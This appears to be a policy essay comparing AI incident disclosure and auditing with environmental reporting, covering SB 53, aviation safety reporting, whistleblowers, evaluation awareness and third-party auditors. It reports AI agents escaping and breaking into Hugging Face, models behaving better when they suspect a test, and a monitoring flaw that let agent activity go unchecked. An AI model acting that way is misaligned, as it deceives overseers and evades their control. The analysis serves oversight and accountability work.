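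| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly reports by the state office | No automatic publication |

The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and explicitly mentions cyberattacks, so it comes closer than California's law to covering an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the public would have learned nothing from a report to the AI Office.

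Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential portal where both developers and the public can report incidents. The portal could help a company that has been hacked, but outsiders can't report an incident they don't know about.

### Public databases and misuse reports

Several groups keep public lists of AI incidents. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. These lists are useful for harms that people can see, such as fake videos of politicians or crashes of self-driving cars, but they miss most of what happens inside a developer's test environment.

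The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Some of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI, but more press attention would also raise the count. If 100 incidents happened every year and journalists covered 20 of them one year and 40 the next, the recorded count would double even though the number of incidents hadn't changed. Journalists are also more likely to cover, and volunteers to notice, incidents that involve well-known companies or happen in English-speaking countries.

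Developers publish reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI has done so since 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude against about 30 organisations. This disclosure was valuable because outsiders would have struggled to identify the model behind the attacks. But such reports cover only misuse that the company detected, and they usually end with the company banning the accounts. Because they show the company stopping misuse as well as failing to prevent it, they are easier to publish than reports of incidents in which the company itself was at fault.

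### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Partly because of this crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and pilots, funds the system, but reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about hazards and publishes many of the reports in a database.

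Pilots who report an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports and has recently received about 100,000 a year. Because people choose whether to report, these numbers can't show how often a problem occurs, but the reports have given safety experts a great deal of information about events they would otherwise not have known about.

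A similar confidential reporting system for AI could have the same benefit but leave the public knowing less. Suppose a developer has 40 minor incidents a year. It might record only the 10 it can't hide if it has to publish each one under its own name, but 35 if it can report them in confidence without being punished. Experts would learn about more incidents and could warn other developers, but customers would lose the 10 named reports that helped them judge the developer. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would also be hard to publish useful details without revealing which company they came from.

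Aviation limits this loss by treating accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes findings that name the airline. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in counts as an accident because it harmed another organisation. An escape that OpenAI stopped inside its own network would be a near miss, and confidential reporting would suit it better. Confidential reporting in aviation mainly protects the person who reports, whereas a developer reporting its own incidents would be seeking protection for the whole company.

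### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that leave no trace outside the company. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. The newspaper learned of the breach from two people who knew about it.

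Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

SB 53 bans developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

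The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who saw AI agents escape might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

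The narrow definition of an incident creates another gap. If the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported, an employee who revealed it couldn't claim that OpenAI had broken the reporting rule. The employee would instead need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken another part of the law, perhaps by making a misleading statement, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

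California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to journalists. European rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Employees' reports to the state of California are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of them, without naming the employees or the companies.

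## Where the comparison between pollution and AI safety holds and where it fails

Kim and Lyon could identify utilities that hid rising emissions because those utilities had to report how much fuel they burned. When an AI agent escapes, the only record may be in the developer's own logs, so the environmental findings can't carry over to AI developers unchanged.

### Scoring an invented developer

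Selective disclosure magnitude is the share of indicators an organization discloses minus the share of damage those indicators cover. To calculate it for an AI developer, a researcher would need a list of risks and an estimate of the damage from each.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security (which could allow a model to be stolen), and social harms such as addiction. Suppose a developer publishes its results for three of these and withholds those on information security. Its absolute ratio is 0.75, but its weighted ratio depends on which expert supplies the weights.

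| Risk | Published | First expert's share of expected damage | Second expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| Unintended behaviour | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| Information security | No | 10% | 50% |
| Social harms | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| **Selective disclosure magnitude** | | **−0.15** | **0.25** |

The same documents look candid to the first expert and misleading to the second. The scores also depend on how a researcher divides the risks. If the researcher splits misuse into cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and fraud, the developer has disclosed six risks out of seven, and its scores rise to −0.04 and 0.36 although its documents have not changed.

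Trucost could multiply tons of a pollutant by a price per ton. People dispute the price, but tons do measure the amount of pollution. Converting a model's score on virology questions into an amount of harm would require estimating how many people might attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how many victims there would be. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their estimates of expected damage are $1 billion and $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues don't assign weights to their categories, and the AI indexes either count every indicator equally or leave the weighing to reviewers.

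Researchers can still check disclosures against a fixed list, or notice when a developer drops a test that it reported for its previous model. These methods don't require damage estimates, but they can't show how much an omission matters.

### Tests that outsiders struggle to repeat

Researchers can estimate a power plant's emissions from fuel records or satellite images without asking its owner. They can also test an AI model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off.

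Few outsiders repeat even the tests they could run. According to *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of pairings of a model and a benchmark (a standard test) have results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Small changes in how a tester runs a model can change its score, so these gaps need not mean that anyone was dishonest. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail that a second tester would need to repeat the test.

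Anka Reuel, who worked on *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra left out details, even the number of items in OpenAI's internal test of how often the model makes things up. That number affects the margin of error, which for a score of 90% is about 8 points if the test has 50 questions but less than 1 point if it has 5,000.

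A factory may run more cleanly during an inspection only if a manager decides it should, whereas an AI model may behave better because it recognises a test, even if nobody at the developer intended or noticed this. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness, which it did not always put into words. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that month, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

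For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it was aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports such signs in 6.8% of the model's turns, while the model voiced a suspicion in 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it could understand the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well.

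An honest report could become badly misleading if models suspect more often that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it thinks are ordinary but in only 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 30% of the developer's tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 7.6%. If it suspects 90% of them, the measured rate is 2.8%. Even if the developer publishes every result, outsiders will think the model behaves better than it does.

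Developers can at least warn readers about this. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, argues that if OpenAI means the model did better on its tests, it should say so instead of calling the model better aligned.

### Dangerous abilities as advertising

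Discharging more arsenic doesn't win a chemical company customers, but a worrying test result can help sell an AI model, because a model that is good at hacking is probably good at other difficult programming too. Anthropic wrote in a system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, which is both a warning and an advertisement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) likewise put GPT-6 Astra's "enormous" benchmark gains and its "Critical" cyber rating in the same sentence.

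A powerful model can also bring unwelcome attention from officials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. A developer may therefore want customers to think its model is powerful and officials to think it is manageable.

The argument that silence should count as bad news requires readers to agree on which news would be bad. If a model's card omits its hacking score, a suspicious customer will assume that the model is weak, while a suspicious official will assume that it is dangerous. American utilities, which faced pressure from both regulators and shareholders, overstated their emission cuts in some reports and understated them in others. Researchers shouldn't assume that AI developers always misstate their capability results in the same direction.

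The comparison with pollution works better for failures that nobody would advertise, such as a model that deceives its users. Developers do disclose some bad news of this kind. In the card for its 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

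### Secrets worth keeping

A full account of how someone defeated an AI system's safeguards could help the next attacker, whereas a factory's arsenic total wouldn't help anyone poison a river. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in how Anthropic monitored the AI agents it used internally. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so the system was much less likely to check it. Publishing the flaw before Anthropic fixed it could have shown people, or the agents themselves, how to avoid the monitor.

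A developer can usually publish the result of a test without the method. For example, it could report that 14 of 100 attempts got past a safeguard, without revealing the prompts that worked. An attacker might use even that figure to decide which company's model to try first, but customers and regulators would learn much more from it.

Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons, and readers can't easily check which reason applies. When METR studied the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let it publish only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, to protect intellectual property. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses this limit and paraphrases some of the other passages. METR's private report to OpenAI had included more than 100 quotations.

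### Few companies and rare disasters

Marquis and colleagues had data on 4,750 companies, while the latest AI Safety Index covers nine. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.67 with nine companies, but only about 0.03 with 4,750. A study of this kind could therefore fail to detect a moderate effect of outside scrutiny on AI developers.

Events also may not reveal what a developer hid. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, everyone eventually learns which activities failed. Severe AI harms may be so rare that a failure never becomes visible, or becomes visible only when a disaster happens. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, or careless, with hidden test results pointing to a 1% yearly chance. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the developer is careless has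 fallen only from 50% to 48%.

This also gives readers, like the players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game, little chance to become more sceptical when a developer discloses nothing. Minor incidents happen more often and readers could learn more from them, but only if developers disclose them.

### Silence and pleading ignorance

Some environmental findings seem to carry over to AI safety. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, punishing companies for partial disclosure makes some of them disclose nothing. Charnock and colleagues fear a similar effect if outside assessments stay voluntary. Developers that let assessors in risk embarrassment and lawsuits they could avoid by refusing, so fewer may volunteer.

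METR also worried that harsh treatment in its Hugging Face report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the activist in the model, who never holds back in this way, a real investigator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism before any company has gone silent.

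Lyon and Maxwell's model also predicts fuller disclosure from companies that everyone knows are well informed. The leading AI developers promise in their safety frameworks to test for certain dangers, so they can't plausibly claim not to know the results. They can more plausibly claim not to know about incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. A duty to monitor AI agents closely could remove this excuse, as environmental management systems do in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

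### Listing the tests that developers don't report

*Evaluation Cards* is a proposed format and a working website that combines published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It can show that a developer left out the settings of a reported test, but not that the developer ran a test and never reported it.

Its blanks don't show this either. These models and benchmarks have about 3.7 million possible pairings but only about 102,000 results, so at least 97% of the pairings are blank. Most of those are probably blank because nobody ran the test.

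A list would be more useful if the developer filed it before seeing any results. If the developer lists six tests and reports five in the system card, readers know that one is missing and can ask why. The framework behind *Evaluation Cards* includes this kind of advance registration but leaves it to separate systems. A developer could still run tests in private and register only those it expected to pass. Someone would have to look at the company's internal records to catch that.

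### Who paid the auditor in Gujarat

An auditor with access to those records won't necessarily report what they contain. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

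Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit system and left the rest under the old one. To check the auditors' readings, they sent engineers to repeat them at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

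| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund that the researchers had raised |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
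| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, the auditors' fee was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Auditors reported that 73% of factories had particle levels in their smoke just below the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so their incentives mattered, not just their honesty or skill. Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator punished serious violations and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment.

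The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They argue that the changes support each other. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, for example, and repeat measurements would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

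### Auditors for AI developers

Illinois's new AI law is closer to Gujarat's old system. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires large developers to "retain" an outside auditor every year. This seems to mean that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, new ways of paying for audits and a body that audits the auditors. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in its growth.

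Changing who pays the investigators would not be enough. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI still decided whether to invite METR, set the scope, and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Gujarat's factories had none of these powers under the reformed system.

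METR acknowledges similar limits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviews how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR explains that any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. But the companies could not veto the report as a whole, and METR published the unflattering main finding that their agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission.

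METR has also disagreed openly with a developer that gave it confidential material. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation can therefore still criticize it, but outsiders can't tell how much criticism that dependence prevents.

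Gujarat's repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI safety than its independent funding. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a regulator can pay auditors for accuracy. A second team could rerun an AI test that has fixed questions and answers, but two careful teams might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

### Assessors inside the company

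Embedded assessors work inside a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitored the company's AI agents, and found a flaw in it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive also promised them ongoing access.

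This arrangement helps with several differences between AI and pollution. Assessors can examine confidential information without publishing it and ask staff about tests that system cards left out. They can also study versions of a model saved during training, which may show bad behaviour that the finished model has learned to conceal. But they can't supply agreed weights for different kinds of damage or make rare disasters easier to predict.

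The value of outside assessment depends heavily on what assessors may publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed reports at least every three months and a narrow right for developers to remove sensitive information. Under the terms that Anthropic's chief executive proposed, a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable but could remove commercially sensitive information, which might include evidence of a serious safety failure. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to tell readers when a removal affects their conclusions, so that readers would at least know something important was missing. They also discuss letting developers block publication, which might persuade more developers to take part but would let them hide the worst findings. If developers can choose when to invite assessors, they may do so mainly when they expect good results.

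People also move between the developers and the organisations that scrutinise them. The contributor notes to *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, show that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, though these moves don't show that anyone softened a judgment, and the state needs the expertise.

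Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, in either direction. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the necessary skills. The same shortage would make it hard to assign auditors at random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and some of them already work with the companies they would audit.
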